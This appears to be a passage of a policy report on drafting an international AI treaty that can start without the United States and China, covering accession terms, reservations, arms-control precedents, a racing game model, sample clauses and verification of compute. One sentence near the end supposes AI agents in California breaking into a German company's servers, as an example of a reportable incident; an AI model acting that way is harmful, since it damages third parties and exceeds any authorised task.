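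The declaration on AI supply chain security does not legally prevent signatories from joining an AI treaty. It is not binding and has no common list of controlled technologies, as 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the Financial Times, notes. Some EU governments still worry that the American rules are broad enough to limit their freedom to regulate. Other countries are engaging with both the United States and China. Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing within days of signing, and Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

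The United States may not tolerate this for long. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters in August, to the 35 countries that had signed a related American statement on AI. In it, the State Department would tell them that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's organisation, but the draft does not name China, and the phrase could easily cover a treaty led by Norway and Finland. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

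The related statement is itself a problem for the treaty, because its signatories committed to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). An American official could quote it against any signatory that later made testing compulsory.

Drafters can at least avoid needless conflict. They could leave chip exports out of the treaty, state that it does not affect supply-chain agreements, and offer its format for incident reports to Pax Silica's working group on security. These steps would make it harder to call the treaty a duplicate. The present US administration would probably still object to compulsory testing, and each government would have to decide whether the tests were worth the dispute.

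## Writing the terms of later accession

If an AI treaty enters into force without the United States and China, its accession terms will decide what either country has to do to join later. Other governments will already have written the rules and hired the inspectors, and neither country is likely to accept all of these arrangements. Drafters can settle many of the accession terms before the treaty opens for signature, when they are under less pressure to satisfy a particular entrant.

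### Who may join, and with what reservations

Any state can join the nuclear weapons ban without the parties' consent. The treaty text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, also sets no closing date for signature, and Kyrgyzstan signed in September 2025, more than four years after the treaty entered into force. An AI treaty should copy both rules. With no closing date, an American president could sign after the treaty entered into force, even if the Senate wasn't ready to vote.

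Some treaties make each newcomer negotiate its own terms. China negotiated for fifteen years before joining the World Trade Organization in 2001, and accepted stricter conditions than the founding members had. It did so because it wanted secure access to their markets. An AI treaty has no comparable benefit to offer, so open accession, which lets states join on the existing terms, is the better choice. A state might join mainly to learn how evaluators catch dangerous models, but the treaty can address this by requiring every party to follow the same security rules to get access to sensitive material.

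Reservations are harder to handle. If a treaty does not mention them, a state can usually attach its own when it joins, and another party's silence for twelve months counts as acceptance. The whaling convention has no rule on reservations. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation to the ban on commercial whaling, which the members accepted by a margin of one vote. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006 as a member in good standing.

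Article 16 of the nuclear ban treaty forbids reservations to any of the treaty's articles. A nuclear-armed state therefore cannot join and keep a few warheads, and a NATO member cannot join and exempt the American bombs on its territory. This rule is sensible for a treaty whose purpose is a complete ban.

A ban on reservations may achieve less with a great power than it appears to. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, but when the US Senate approved it in 1997, it attached 28 conditions and asserted a constitutional right to make reservations. Congress then passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. The other parties have mostly had to accept this.

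The Law of the Sea Convention takes a middle course that would suit an AI treaty better. It forbids reservations in general but lists certain disputes, such as those about military activities, that a state may exclude from compulsory settlement. China used this option in 2006. An AI treaty could let a state refuse compulsory arbitration, or keep inspectors out of named military sites if it offered some other way to check them. Each exclusion should expire after five years unless the state renews it. The treaty should permit no reservations to the duties to report incidents, allow testing and observe any limits on training.

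### How Article 4 of the nuclear ban admits a nuclear-armed state

Article 4 gives a nuclear-armed state two ways to join, which the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* calls "destroy and join" and "join and destroy".

A state that destroys its weapons before joining can work at its own pace, because the treaty does not yet bind it. Once it joins, it must cooperate with an international authority that verifies the elimination of its weapons programme. It must also start negotiating an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within 180 days and bring it into force within 18 months.

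Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that joins while it still has nuclear weapons must take them off operational status immediately. It has 30 days to declare them and 60 days to submit a legally binding plan for destroying them and related facilities. The state negotiates the plan with an international authority, and the next meeting of the parties then considers it for approval. The treaty left the deadline for destruction to the first meeting of the parties, which in 2022 set it at ten years, with a possible extension of up to five. A state that hosts another country's nuclear weapons has at most 90 days to have them removed. The disarming state is expected to pay for the destruction and its verification.

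South Africa is the precedent for disarming first. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said at the treaty's Review Conference that it was the only country to have developed nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026). It dismantled six bombs, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and revealed in 1993 that the bombs had existed. The IAEA then had to reconstruct the programme's history from records and measurements of nuclear material. Article 4 would not apply to South Africa, because the article covers only states that had weapons after 7 July 2017.

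The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for letting states join a treaty before they meet its requirements. It gave them ten years to destroy their chemical weapons, with a possible extension of up to five. The United States joined with nearly 28,000 tonnes of these weapons and finished destroying them in July 2023, more than eleven years after the extended deadline. It stayed in the convention and under inspection throughout, so joining first can work even when a state misses its deadline.

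Article 4 lets an entrant possess its nuclear weapons while it destroys them, but does not exempt it from the ban on threatening to use them. The entrant would therefore have to give up nuclear deterrence on the day it became a party, while its rivals kept theirs. Any state with a nuclear-armed enemy would probably refuse to join first.

The parties have not yet designated the authority that is supposed to verify all this. If a nuclear-armed state joined before they did, the UN Secretary-General would have to call an extraordinary meeting. In March 2025 the working group on Article 4, led by Malaysia and New Zealand, described preparing verification rules as a "multi-year mission", according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2025). Austria wanted to draw on the IAEA's experience in South Africa and to have the organisation that runs the test ban's monitoring network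 check the ban on testing.

The delay has done no harm so far, since nobody has applied. According to WPXI, all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the Review Conference, although they could have attended as observers, as 46 other countries did. A similar delay would do more damage in an AI treaty, because a government's willingness to join might last only a short time after a serious accident or before an election. The treaty should name its verifying body from the start, and the preparatory commission can have inspectors trained before any great power applies.

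The working group did describe a promising way to verify disarmament without exposing secrets. A disarming state would move all its fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs, into a closed area under IAEA monitoring. It would then open the rest of its weapons complex to inspectors, who would check that no material or warheads remained there. They would measure how much material left the closed area for disposal but would never see a warhead's design.

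### The same steps for a state with frontier AI

Requiring states to disarm before joining makes little sense for AI. A company can delete a model, but a copy fits on a few hard drives, and no inspector could later prove that none had survived. Inspectors could weigh South Africa's uranium, and the closest physical equivalent in AI is the chips, which are expensive, bulky in large numbers, and made by very few companies. An AI treaty should therefore let states join before they disarm, and apply most of its checks to computing sites.

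| When | Nuclear ban, joining with weapons | AI treaty, joining with frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Take weapons off operational status | Freeze: start no training run larger than the largest already completed |
| Within 30 days | Declare weapons | Declare large models and computing sites |
| Within 60 days | Submit a plan for destruction | Submit a timetable for meeting the treaty's limits |
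| Within 6 months | No fixed date for first inspection | Admit inspectors to every declared site |
| Final deadline | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 2 years, plus up to 1 |

The periods in the last column are suggestions. The final deadline has to be short because ten years would cover many generations of models.

An entrant's declaration depends heavily on the threshold. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They chose a low threshold to stop developers from splitting a large training run among many small sites. That threshold makes sense for a ban on superintelligence backed by American and Chinese intelligence agencies, but a new inspectorate with a small budget could not visit so many sites. The first declarations might cover only clusters of at least 10,000 such chips, worth roughly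 $300 million at the same price, and the parties could lower the threshold as they hired more inspectors.

The draft also counts any further training of a model built before the agreement as "post-training", which it caps at 10^23 computing operations, a tenth of the cap on new training. Companies could keep running their old models but could not develop them into much stronger ones. An entrant to an AI treaty would need a rule like this, because an American government is unlikely to order its companies to delete products that millions of people use.

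Inspection could follow the closed-area model. The state would gather its most powerful chips at declared sites, where inspectors would check what the chips were being used for. It would also open its other large data centres so that inspectors could confirm no frontier training took place there. Nobody would need to see a model's weights. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first, until chips can report reliably on their own use. In *Part III* of a series on such chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for every device. The device would lock if the processors' outputs did not match, so each side could trust it without trusting the other side's component. This method would take years to develop, so a treaty should permit it but not depend on it.

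A freeze and a full declaration should apply to the United States and China only once both have joined, because it would be reckless for either to accept them while its rival stayed outside. If only one joined, it would begin with incident reports and testing. It could also deposit a sealed list of its computing sites, to be opened when its rival did the same. The list would make it harder to hide sites built in the meantime.

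### The seabed agreement of 1994

The Law of the Sea Convention is the clearest case of governments rewriting a treaty to bring in a holdout. The negotiating conference adopted it in 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it. President Reagan accepted most of the text but objected to Part XI, the rules for mining the deep seabed. These rules limited production, obliged mining companies to sell their technology, and gave the United States no guaranteed seat on the council that would run the system. They also allowed amendments to bind a party that had voted against them.

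Other industrial countries shared many of the objections. In November 1993 Guyana supplied the sixtieth ratification, which set entry into force for a year later. By then nearly all the parties were developing countries, and they would have to run a seabed authority with no mining companies among its members and very little money. The UN Secretary-General had been holding talks on a compromise since 1990, and in July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement on Part XI by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions.

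The agreement is a separate treaty that prevails over Part XI wherever the two conflict. It removed the production limits and the forced sale of technology, and set aside the clause that let amendments bind unwilling parties. It reserved a council seat for the United States without naming it, by giving the seat to the state with the largest economy on the day the convention entered into force. It also let three of the four largest consumers of seabed minerals on the council block a decision.

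Any state that ratified the Law of the Sea Convention after July 1994 automatically accepted the 1994 agreement changing its seabed mining rules, so no new member could choose the old rules. Existing parties could accept the agreement by signing it and then raising no objection for a year. Governments began to apply it provisionally on the day the convention entered into force.

Germany and Australia joined the convention within months, and France, Japan, China, Britain and Russia followed by the end of 1997. The United States signed the agreement in July 1994, and President Clinton sent both texts to the Senate that October. A Senate committee approved them in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on them. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, enough to defeat a treaty. In April 2025, President Trump told officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine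 the international seabed under American law alone.

The other governments had met nearly all of Reagan's published objections, so the remaining obstacle was the Senate rather than the text. The concessions were still worthwhile because they brought in most of the other industrial states. Before an AI treaty's members rewrite anything for Washington, they should ask whether the change would also attract countries such as Japan, India or South Korea. A change that would help only the United States should take effect only on the day the United States joins.

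### China, France and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China and France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 without any change to its text, because both already met its definition of a nuclear-weapon state, which is one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They could therefore keep their weapons without accepting the inspections required of non-nuclear members, and both continued testing until 1996.

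Joining also gave them influence. Each gained a veto over amendments, which need the approval of every nuclear-weapon state that is a party. Each also gained a vote on whether to extend the treaty, which the parties were due to decide in 1995. In return, they promised not to help other states get nuclear weapons. That promise was valuable because China is widely believed to have helped Pakistan's weapons programme in the 1980s.

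India, Israel and Pakistan could join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only by giving up their weapons, because they had not tested any by 1967. The treaty's parties still call on them to join "without further delay and without preconditions, as non-nuclear-weapon States", according to a United Nations conference document. None of the three has come close to agreeing.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave milder terms to states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967. An AI treaty might likewise offer milder terms to countries that already had frontier models on a certain date. The date would have to fall before negotiators published the idea, or companies would race to qualify. The 1967 date met this condition, because the treaty did not open for signature until July 1968. But a fixed date would also shut out any country that caught up later, and AI companies can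 catch up faster than nuclear programmes did. The treaty's terms would be safer if they depended on the models a state has when it joins and if every exemption were temporary.

### A protocol, an amendment or a reserved seat

An AI treaty could make room for a latecomer in any of the ways compared below, and could combine them.

| Method | Who must agree | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
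| Separate protocol | Only the states that join it | Leaves the original duties intact | Different states may have different duties |
| Amendment at a review conference | Usually two-thirds of the parties, followed by ratifications | One text for everyone | Slow, and reopens settled questions |
| Reserved council seat | Nobody, if the original text provides it | Offers influence from the first day | Other members may resent the privilege |

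Amending the treaty is the least attractive option. Under the nuclear ban treaty, an amendment would now need 50 votes and then 38 ratifications, and it would bind only the parties that had ratified it. A great power that asked for an amendment would have to wait years to see whether it took effect.

A protocol is better for terms specific to the United States and China, such as the inspection of very large computing sites. Article 8 of the nuclear ban treaty similarly lets its parties consider additional protocols on eliminating weapons programmes. The AI treaty's members could negotiate a protocol with the two countries while the members' existing duties continued unchanged. The protocol should only add duties to the main treaty or set a timetable for meeting them. If it could override the treaty, as the seabed agreement overrides the Law of the Sea Convention, the members would have to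 approve it as carefully as an amendment.

The reserved seats belong in the original text. Following the 1994 wording, it could set aside two council seats for the states with the most AI computing capacity on a fixed date and leave them empty until those states joined. The seats should carry no veto, unlike those in the council that Scher and colleagues propose. The two governments may consider a seat without a veto inadequate, but the United States has long sat on the IAEA's board without one.

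### What each government needs at home

A country's own constitution can stop it from joining on terms its leaders like.

| Route | Who approves | Earlier use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US treaty | President and two-thirds of the senators voting | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 34 senators can block it |
| US agreement approved by Congress | President and a majority in both houses | Interim agreement on strategic arms, 1972 | A Senate minority can usually delay the vote |
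| US executive agreement | President alone | Paris Agreement, 2016 | The next president can easily leave |
| Chinese ratification | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Paris Agreement, 2016 | Depends on a prior decision by the party leadership |

An American president can join an international agreement without Congress only where existing law gives the government the powers it needs. President Obama joined the Minamata Convention on mercury this way in 2013, because American environmental law already covered its requirements. Existing law might also cover incident reporting and some government testing of AI models. A binding limit on private training runs would almost certainly need a new law. Another statute forbids the president to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress, and lawyers would disagree about whether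 a frontier model counts as an armament.

Drafters can make it easier for a US president to join by allowing "ratification, acceptance, approval or accession", much as Article 14 of the nuclear ban treaty does. All four have the same international effect, so the treaty would not require the United States to seek the Senate's consent. It would also help to put the lighter duties in the main treaty and the limits on training in a protocol. A president could then accept the treaty under existing law and ask Congress to approve the protocol later.

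In China, the Standing Committee decides on ratification and the president carries out its decision. Chinese law requires the committee's approval for certain treaties, including those that conflict with existing statutes. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve accession to less important ones. The Standing Committee normally meets about every two months and does not reject treaties that the leadership wants, but the leadership can delay ratification indefinitely. China signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 and has still not ratified it.

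The two countries therefore present different risks. After China signs, it is hard to predict when it will ratify, but its ratification would probably last. An American president may try to join and fail, or may join and have a successor withdraw.

### When the leading power gains by joining

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to study when two rival powers would keep to an AI agreement, and then apply it to the decision to enter one. Each power gets 1 if both cooperate. If they race, the winner gets more than 1 and the loser gets 0. The race may also end in a catastrophe, such as a war or the loss of control over an AI system, and then both get 0.

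Staying outside is worth V × (1 − p) × w to the leading power, where V is the value of winning, p is the chance of catastrophe and w is the leader's chance of winning. Joining is better whenever that product is less than 1. The table uses 1.5 for V, which Aarne and Petrie consider a reasonable upper figure because they think states value extra power, but not nearly as much as keeping what they have.

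| Leader's chance of winning | Staying out, 10% chance of catastrophe | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 1.08 | 0.95 |

With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader should join if its chance of winning is below about 74 per cent. Aarne and Petrie say that joining may still make sense for a leader with an 80 per cent chance. The table shows that this is true only if the risk of catastrophe is somewhat higher or winning is worth less. If the chance of catastrophe were above one in three, the leader should join even if it were certain to win.

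The weaker power can also offer concessions. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race and the race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leader needs a payoff just over 0.08 higher to prefer joining. The weaker power would get 1 from an agreement but only 0.27 from the race, so it could give up much more than 0.08 and still be better off. It might offer the leader a larger share of permitted computing or a later deadline.

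This is encouraging, but the result depends on what each government believes. An administration that put the chance of catastrophe near zero and expected to win would value the race at well over 1, and no likely concession from China would be enough to change its mind. The game also treats defeat by a rival as equally bad as extinction. Aarne and Petrie accept that most governments would prefer defeat to extinction, which makes racing more tempting than the table suggests.

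The payoff of 1 is available only if both powers take part, so in this game the United States has no reason to accept limits while China stays out. The middle powers can still affect the game by training inspectors and testing equipment, which would help the parties detect cheating sooner and so reduce what a cheat gains. A serious incident that raised both governments' estimates of the risk would probably have a larger effect, and the treaty should allow both to join quickly if that happened.

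### If only one of them is willing

If China applied to join in 2029 while the United States still refused, the members should let it in. They would gain incident reports from Chinese companies and access to Chinese evaluators, and the limits on training would not take effect until the United States accepted them too. The main danger is that some American officials would describe the treaty as a Chinese project and press allies to leave. Admitting the United States without China would cause less trouble among the likely members, though China might then object to rules it had no part in writing.

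If the United States and China joined at the same time, neither would have to fear being bound first. This has worked before. The United States and the Soviet Union deposited their ratifications of the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the same day in March 1970. Greece and Türkiye, which had mined parts of their border, joined the Mine Ban Convention together in September 2003. On 3 September 2016, China's Standing Committee approved the Paris Agreement, and Xi and Obama handed over their countries' instruments in Hangzhou the same day.

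An AI treaty could also allow a linked deposit, in which a state submits its instrument of accession on the condition that it takes effect only when a named rival's does. The text should expressly permit this, since the depositary might otherwise refuse a conditional instrument. China would probably want to see any US Senate conditions before committing. The practical order would be a Senate vote, then a decision in Beijing, and then a joint deposit.

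However, a link gives each power a veto over the other's entry, much as the test ban's list does. The link should therefore cover only the protocol on training limits, so that either state can join the main treaty at any time. A linked instrument should also lapse after two years unless the state renews it, so that a government cannot claim credit indefinitely for an offer it no longer intends to honor.

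Even if the United States and China join together, one could later leave. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice while China remained bound, which mattered little because China had set its own target. An AI treaty should let either power suspend the training cap as soon as the other leaves or openly breaks the limits.

### Stopping an entrant from weakening the treaty

A powerful state can weaken a treaty by demanding concessions before it joins. In 2001, when the Kyoto Protocol's supporters needed Russia to ratify, they nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests, from about 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. The best protection is to bring the treaty into force first, because its members can then refuse a bad offer and still have a treaty. They should also agree in advance which terms an entrant can negotiate. These might include its timetable, its inspection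 arrangements and its share of the budget, but not the duty to test models or report incidents.

After a newcomer joins, its influence over other parties is a greater danger than its own vote. The United States would have one vote among perhaps forty, but many of the other parties would depend on it for chips or military protection. Voting rules can limit the damage, as they did in the International Whaling Commission. In 2006, after more countries that favoured whaling had joined, the commission passed a declaration against the ban on commercial whaling by 33 votes to 32. The ban survived because lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes.

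An AI treaty could let two-thirds of the parties tighten a technical limit but require three-quarters to loosen one, and only after the technical body had published its assessment of the risk. This rule would worry the states the treaty is meant to attract. The United States objected in 1982 to a seabed regime that could change without its consent, and it would object to this rule too. To address this, the treaty could exempt each state, for five years after it joined, from any limit stricter than the one in force on the day it joined, unless the state agreed to it.

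Drafters also have to decide what happens when the parties cannot agree. Aarne and Petrie consider chips that stop working unless an agreed set of governments regularly approves new rules for them. Any government whose approval was essential could then refuse to sign until it won concessions. They suggest letting some of the governments extend the existing rules, or having the chips fall back on a restrictive set of basic rules. The simplest equivalent in a treaty is to keep an existing limit in force until the parties replace it. A country that joined later and wanted a weaker limit would then gain nothing by blocking a decision.

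Finally, a new party should not vote on technical limits until inspectors have checked its first declaration. Similarly, a country that accedes to the Antarctic Treaty takes part in decisions only once it carries out substantial research in Antarctica. China acceded in June 1983, built a research station, and gained full rights in October 1985. Under such a rule, the United States or China could speak at every AI treaty meeting from the day it joined, and could get its vote within months by opening its sites promptly. The treaty should also give inspectors a deadline, so that existing members could not withhold the vote by delaying the inspection.

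## A worked set of clauses, tested against four outcomes

The nine clauses below illustrate how an AI treaty could take effect without the United States and China and admit them later. No government has proposed this text, and its numbers are only starting points for negotiation. A real treaty would also need definitions and technical annexes.

### The sample clauses

> Clause 1 (entry into force). This treaty enters into force 90 days after its twentieth ratification or accession, if at least four of these seven have joined: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. The European Union does not count towards the twenty if any of its member states has joined separately.

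The seven have large AI markets or make things that chip factories need, and it would take four of them to block the treaty. The last sentence prevents double counting.

> Clause 2 (fallback). If the treaty is not in force eighteen months after it opens for signature, any state that has ratified may declare that it waives the conditions in Clause 1. The treaty enters into force among the declaring states 30 days after the tenth declaration.

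Four reluctant governments can therefore delay the treaty but not stop it. A state that ratified on the understanding that larger economies would join can choose not to make a declaration.

> Clause 3 (duties from the first day). Each party reports serious AI incidents on its territory to the others within 72 hours, shares its evaluations of frontier models and keeps the weights of such models secure. Its public bodies, hospitals and utilities may not start using a frontier model until any party's official evaluators have passed it. No party may make reservations to this clause.

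These duties help the parties even if nobody else joins. According to BetaKit, the governments that signed the Paris text have already agreed to related duties, such as disclosing the capabilities and risks of frontier models. The testing rule binds the user, so it also covers models from suppliers with no office in any party's territory.

> Clause 4 (training limit). No party permits a training run larger than the largest that any party has declared by the day this clause takes effect. Parties open their large computing sites to inspectors. The clause takes effect once both the United States and China have accepted it and stops applying if either is no longer bound. Those two states may join the treaty without accepting this clause.

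The limit depends on what companies have built at the time, so nobody has to guess now what size of model will be dangerous in 2035. Letting states accept the duties separately would allow an American president to take on the lighter ones first.

> Clause 5 (relaxing the limit). If the technical body finds that a developer in a non-party has trained a model above the limit, or released one above the capability level in Annex B, any party may permit models up to the size or level reached. The finding lapses after a year unless the body renews it.

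This protects parties from being overtaken by a country outside the treaty. The yearly lapse lets the limit tighten again, which the London naval limits could not do.

> Clause 6 (equivalence). The parties may, by a two-thirds vote, recognise for two years a named test run by a named institution in a non-party. A model that passes it needs no other test for the same risk. Non-parties may observe technical meetings, and they receive urgent warnings.

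A joint vote makes it harder for a powerful outsider to get a weak test accepted.

> Clause 7 (later accession). Any state may join at any time. The United States and China begin with the duties in Clause 3. Once both have accepted Clause 4, each declares its large models and computing sites within 30 days, submits a timetable within 60, admits inspectors within six months and complies fully within two years.

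Neither power has to reveal its computing sites while its rival stays outside.

> Clause 8 (council seats). Two of the council's fifteen seats remain empty until the United States and China join. No seat carries a veto. A new party votes on technical limits once inspectors have checked its first declaration.

The reserved seats give both countries some influence on arrival, and the delayed vote gives them a reason to open their sites quickly.

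> Clause 9 (changes and exit). Two-thirds of the parties may tighten a technical limit, and three-quarters may loosen one. An entrant may negotiate its timetable, inspection arrangements and share of the budget, but not Clause 3. A party may withdraw on a year's notice, or suspend Clause 4 for itself on 30 days' notice if it names the event that justifies the suspension.

Finke notes that the 1991 START arms treaty allowed withdrawal on six months' notice. Miotti's draft AI treaty does the same, but parties that share evaluators need a longer notice period. The right to suspend gives a worried government an option short of leaving. Russia suspended its participation in the later New START treaty even though the text did not provide for suspension.

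### How the two numbers affect the start

Earlier arms treaties suggest how quickly the seven listed parties might act. The table shows how many months passed after each treaty opened for signature before four of the seven had joined, and before six had. Germany stands in for the EU, which could not join these treaties.

| Treaty | Four of the seven | Six of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Convention | 10 months | Not yet |
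| Arms Trade Treaty | 12 months | 72 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 32 months | 44 months |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Not yet | Not yet |

India and South Korea have never joined the Mine Ban Convention, and Canada took six years to join the Arms Trade Treaty. Requiring six of the seven states to join would have delayed both treaties for years after most of the seven were ready.

The next table applies these times to an AI treaty that opens for signature in January 2028, without the fallback. Each date is 90 days after both conditions are met. The ranges for the seven listed parties are based on the Arms Trade Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and those for the total count are based on the Arms Trade Treaty and the nuclear ban.

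| Ratifications | Required from the seven | Refusals among the seven that block it | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Four | Four | April 2029 to December 2030 |
| 50 | Four | Four | August 2029 to May 2031 |
| 20 | Six | Two | December 2031 to April 2034, or never |
| 50 | Six | Two | December 2031 to April 2034, or never |

Raising the number of ratifications required from 20 to 50 delays entry into force by only about five months, because the listed parties take nearly as long to ratify as the other states do. Requiring six of the seven listed parties instead of four delays it by years and lets any two of them, such as India and South Korea, block the treaty. If negotiators have to give way on one of these numbers, they should accept the higher total.

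If Australia, Canada and the EU join, the treaty still needs a fourth party to enter into force. Britain seems the most likely. It did not back the September Call, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised at the UN General Assembly to lead on a global AI agreement, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Britain also holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and its government is considering a law on reporting serious AI incidents, which would cover part of Clause 3.

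The four-state blocking threshold is less reassuring than it looks, because the United States could try to assemble a blocking group from outside the treaty. At least six of the seven already work with it through Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative. The State Department has said that countries cannot be trusted partners there while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence", according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. Some governments might also prefer to bargain with Washington alone. A newsletter post from the research group Forethought advises democracies with influence over AI to help the United States beat China and use that help as leverage. It names Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the first four are enough to block Clause 1.

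With the fallback, ten willing states could bring the treaty into force from about August 2029 in every row of the table. Trade negotiators learned the value of such a clause from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which could not enter into force without members producing 85 per cent of the group's output. The United States produced more than half, so when it withdrew in 2017, the other eleven countries had to negotiate a new agreement, which entered into force in 2018 and later admitted Britain, as the Liechtenstein think tank ECAEF recounts. More recently, 66 members of the World Trade Organization adopted interim arrangements to bring rules on digital trade into force while they keep trying to add them to the organisation's rulebook (WITA's *A Middle Power Agenda for the Global Trading System*).

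The fallback brings back the problem of a treaty among small countries, since ten of them could use it. That seems acceptable, because they could still share incident reports and test results, and the larger economies would have had eighteen months to shape the treaty by joining.

None of this shortens the negotiations before signature. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, objected to the Call, arguing that a worldwide agreement takes years while companies carry on (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He would rather enforce existing European and computer-crime laws and make developers liable. Governments can do that while they negotiate, and those that do should find Clause 3 easier to carry out.

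### What the parties would have to measure

The relaxing clause works only if someone can tell what a developer in a non-party has trained. Scher and colleagues list ways of finding AI chips, including supply-chain records, monitoring of power consumption, open-source research, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections. A non-party can refuse inspections and need not report anything, but the other methods can work from outside its borders.

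These methods detect chips rather than training runs. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for three months at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, about 75 times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. It could also spend those months answering users' questions. Telling the two uses apart requires on-site inspectors, so outsiders can estimate the largest model a site could have trained, but usually not whether it trained one.

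The problem is limited because the training limit applies only once the United States and China have both accepted it, and their intelligence agencies would then have good reasons to watch everyone else. But both governments would have a motive to exaggerate, since a finding against a non-party would free their own companies to train larger models. The technical body should accept a claim about a secret training run only if at least two parties supply separate evidence and the body can check some of that evidence itself.

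A released model is much easier to judge because any evaluator can test it, so the clause includes a capability level as well as a size. Size alone would also become outdated quickly, since better algorithms and data make models trained with the same amount of computing more capable every year. Choosing the capability level will be difficult, though, and the September Call does not suggest one.

The fixed limit of 10^24 operations in the existing drafts would fail immediately. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, took about five times that many. If a country outside the treaty had a model trained with that many operations, the limit would loosen on the day it took effect.

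The reporting duty also needs a definition of an AI incident. The Tribune's writer observes that the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, and that no shared definition exists for AI. The definition should cover incidents that cause damage in a member state as well as those where the system runs in one. If AI agents running in California broke into a German company's servers, Germany would then have to report it, even if the United States had not joined the treaty.

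### The four outcomes

| Outcome | Duties in effect | Who gains most | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both powers stay out for ten years | Reporting, testing and security | Parties with few evaluators of their own | Parties exempt popular models from testing |
| China joins alone | The same, now including China | Countries that use Chinese models, and China's diplomats | Other parties report fewer incidents |
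| The United States joins alone | The same, now including the United States | Nearly every party, and American AI companies | Washington cuts its evaluators' staff |
| Both offer to join after a rewrite | The same during the talks, and the training limit if both accept it | The two powers, and everyone else if the limit holds | Parties suspend testing while they negotiate |

#### Both powers stay out for ten years

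Recent evidence suggests this is the most likely outcome. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects centralised international control of AI. When officials from 85 countries met in Spain in February 2026 to discuss military AI, neither the United States nor China would sign even a non-binding declaration on principles such as human oversight of weapons (Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026)).

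The treaty could still be useful for a decade. Members of the World Trade Organization set up their own appeals arrangement after the United States disabled the official one. Their arrangement now covers most world trade without American participation, and four more countries joined it in 2025, according to WITA.

The testing rule would face the most pressure. If an American company refused to submit its best model, the parties' hospitals and ministries would have to do without it. Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. A health minister who needed the model would ask for an exemption, and once Germany had granted one, Kenya would have little reason to keep enforcing the rule. One emergency exemption would not matter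 much, but several in the first two years would suggest the rule was collapsing.

Chinese models pose a different problem because many are free to download. No seller has to submit them for evaluation, so the parties would have to choose which models to test and pay for the tests themselves. A hospital could wait for the results before using a model, but the treaty would not stop a private user from downloading it immediately.

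The training limit would also become outdated while it went unused. Scher and colleagues warn that the spread of AI hardware and a less concentrated supply chain could eventually make reliable monitoring impossible, and that both become more likely the longer an agreement takes. Clause 4 updates its limit but not its inspection methods, so the parties should review those methods every two or three years and drop the clause if inspectors no longer believe they could enforce it.

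#### China joins alone

Chinese membership would fill a large gap. An article in The Indian Express notes that China's downloadable models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and argues that no regime for the most capable systems can succeed without China. As a party, China would have to report incidents on its territory and share its evaluations of models that other members use, but the training limit would still not be in effect.

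The draft could leave China on the council for years without a vote on technical limits. A new party cannot vote on them until inspectors have checked its first declaration (Clause 8), but China need not declare its computing sites until the United States accepts the training limit (Clause 7). The United States would therefore decide when China could vote, and China would be right to object. The drafters should let a power that joins without the other vote on testing standards after a year of satisfactory incident reports, and keep the longer wait only for votes on the training limit.

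Other members might become more guarded. A detailed incident report can reveal an exploitable weakness, and Australia or Japan may not want to send one to Beijing. If reports became fewer or vaguer soon after China joined, members would probably be sharing the full versions privately. The treaty could reduce this risk by letting a party withhold technical details until it had fixed the fault.

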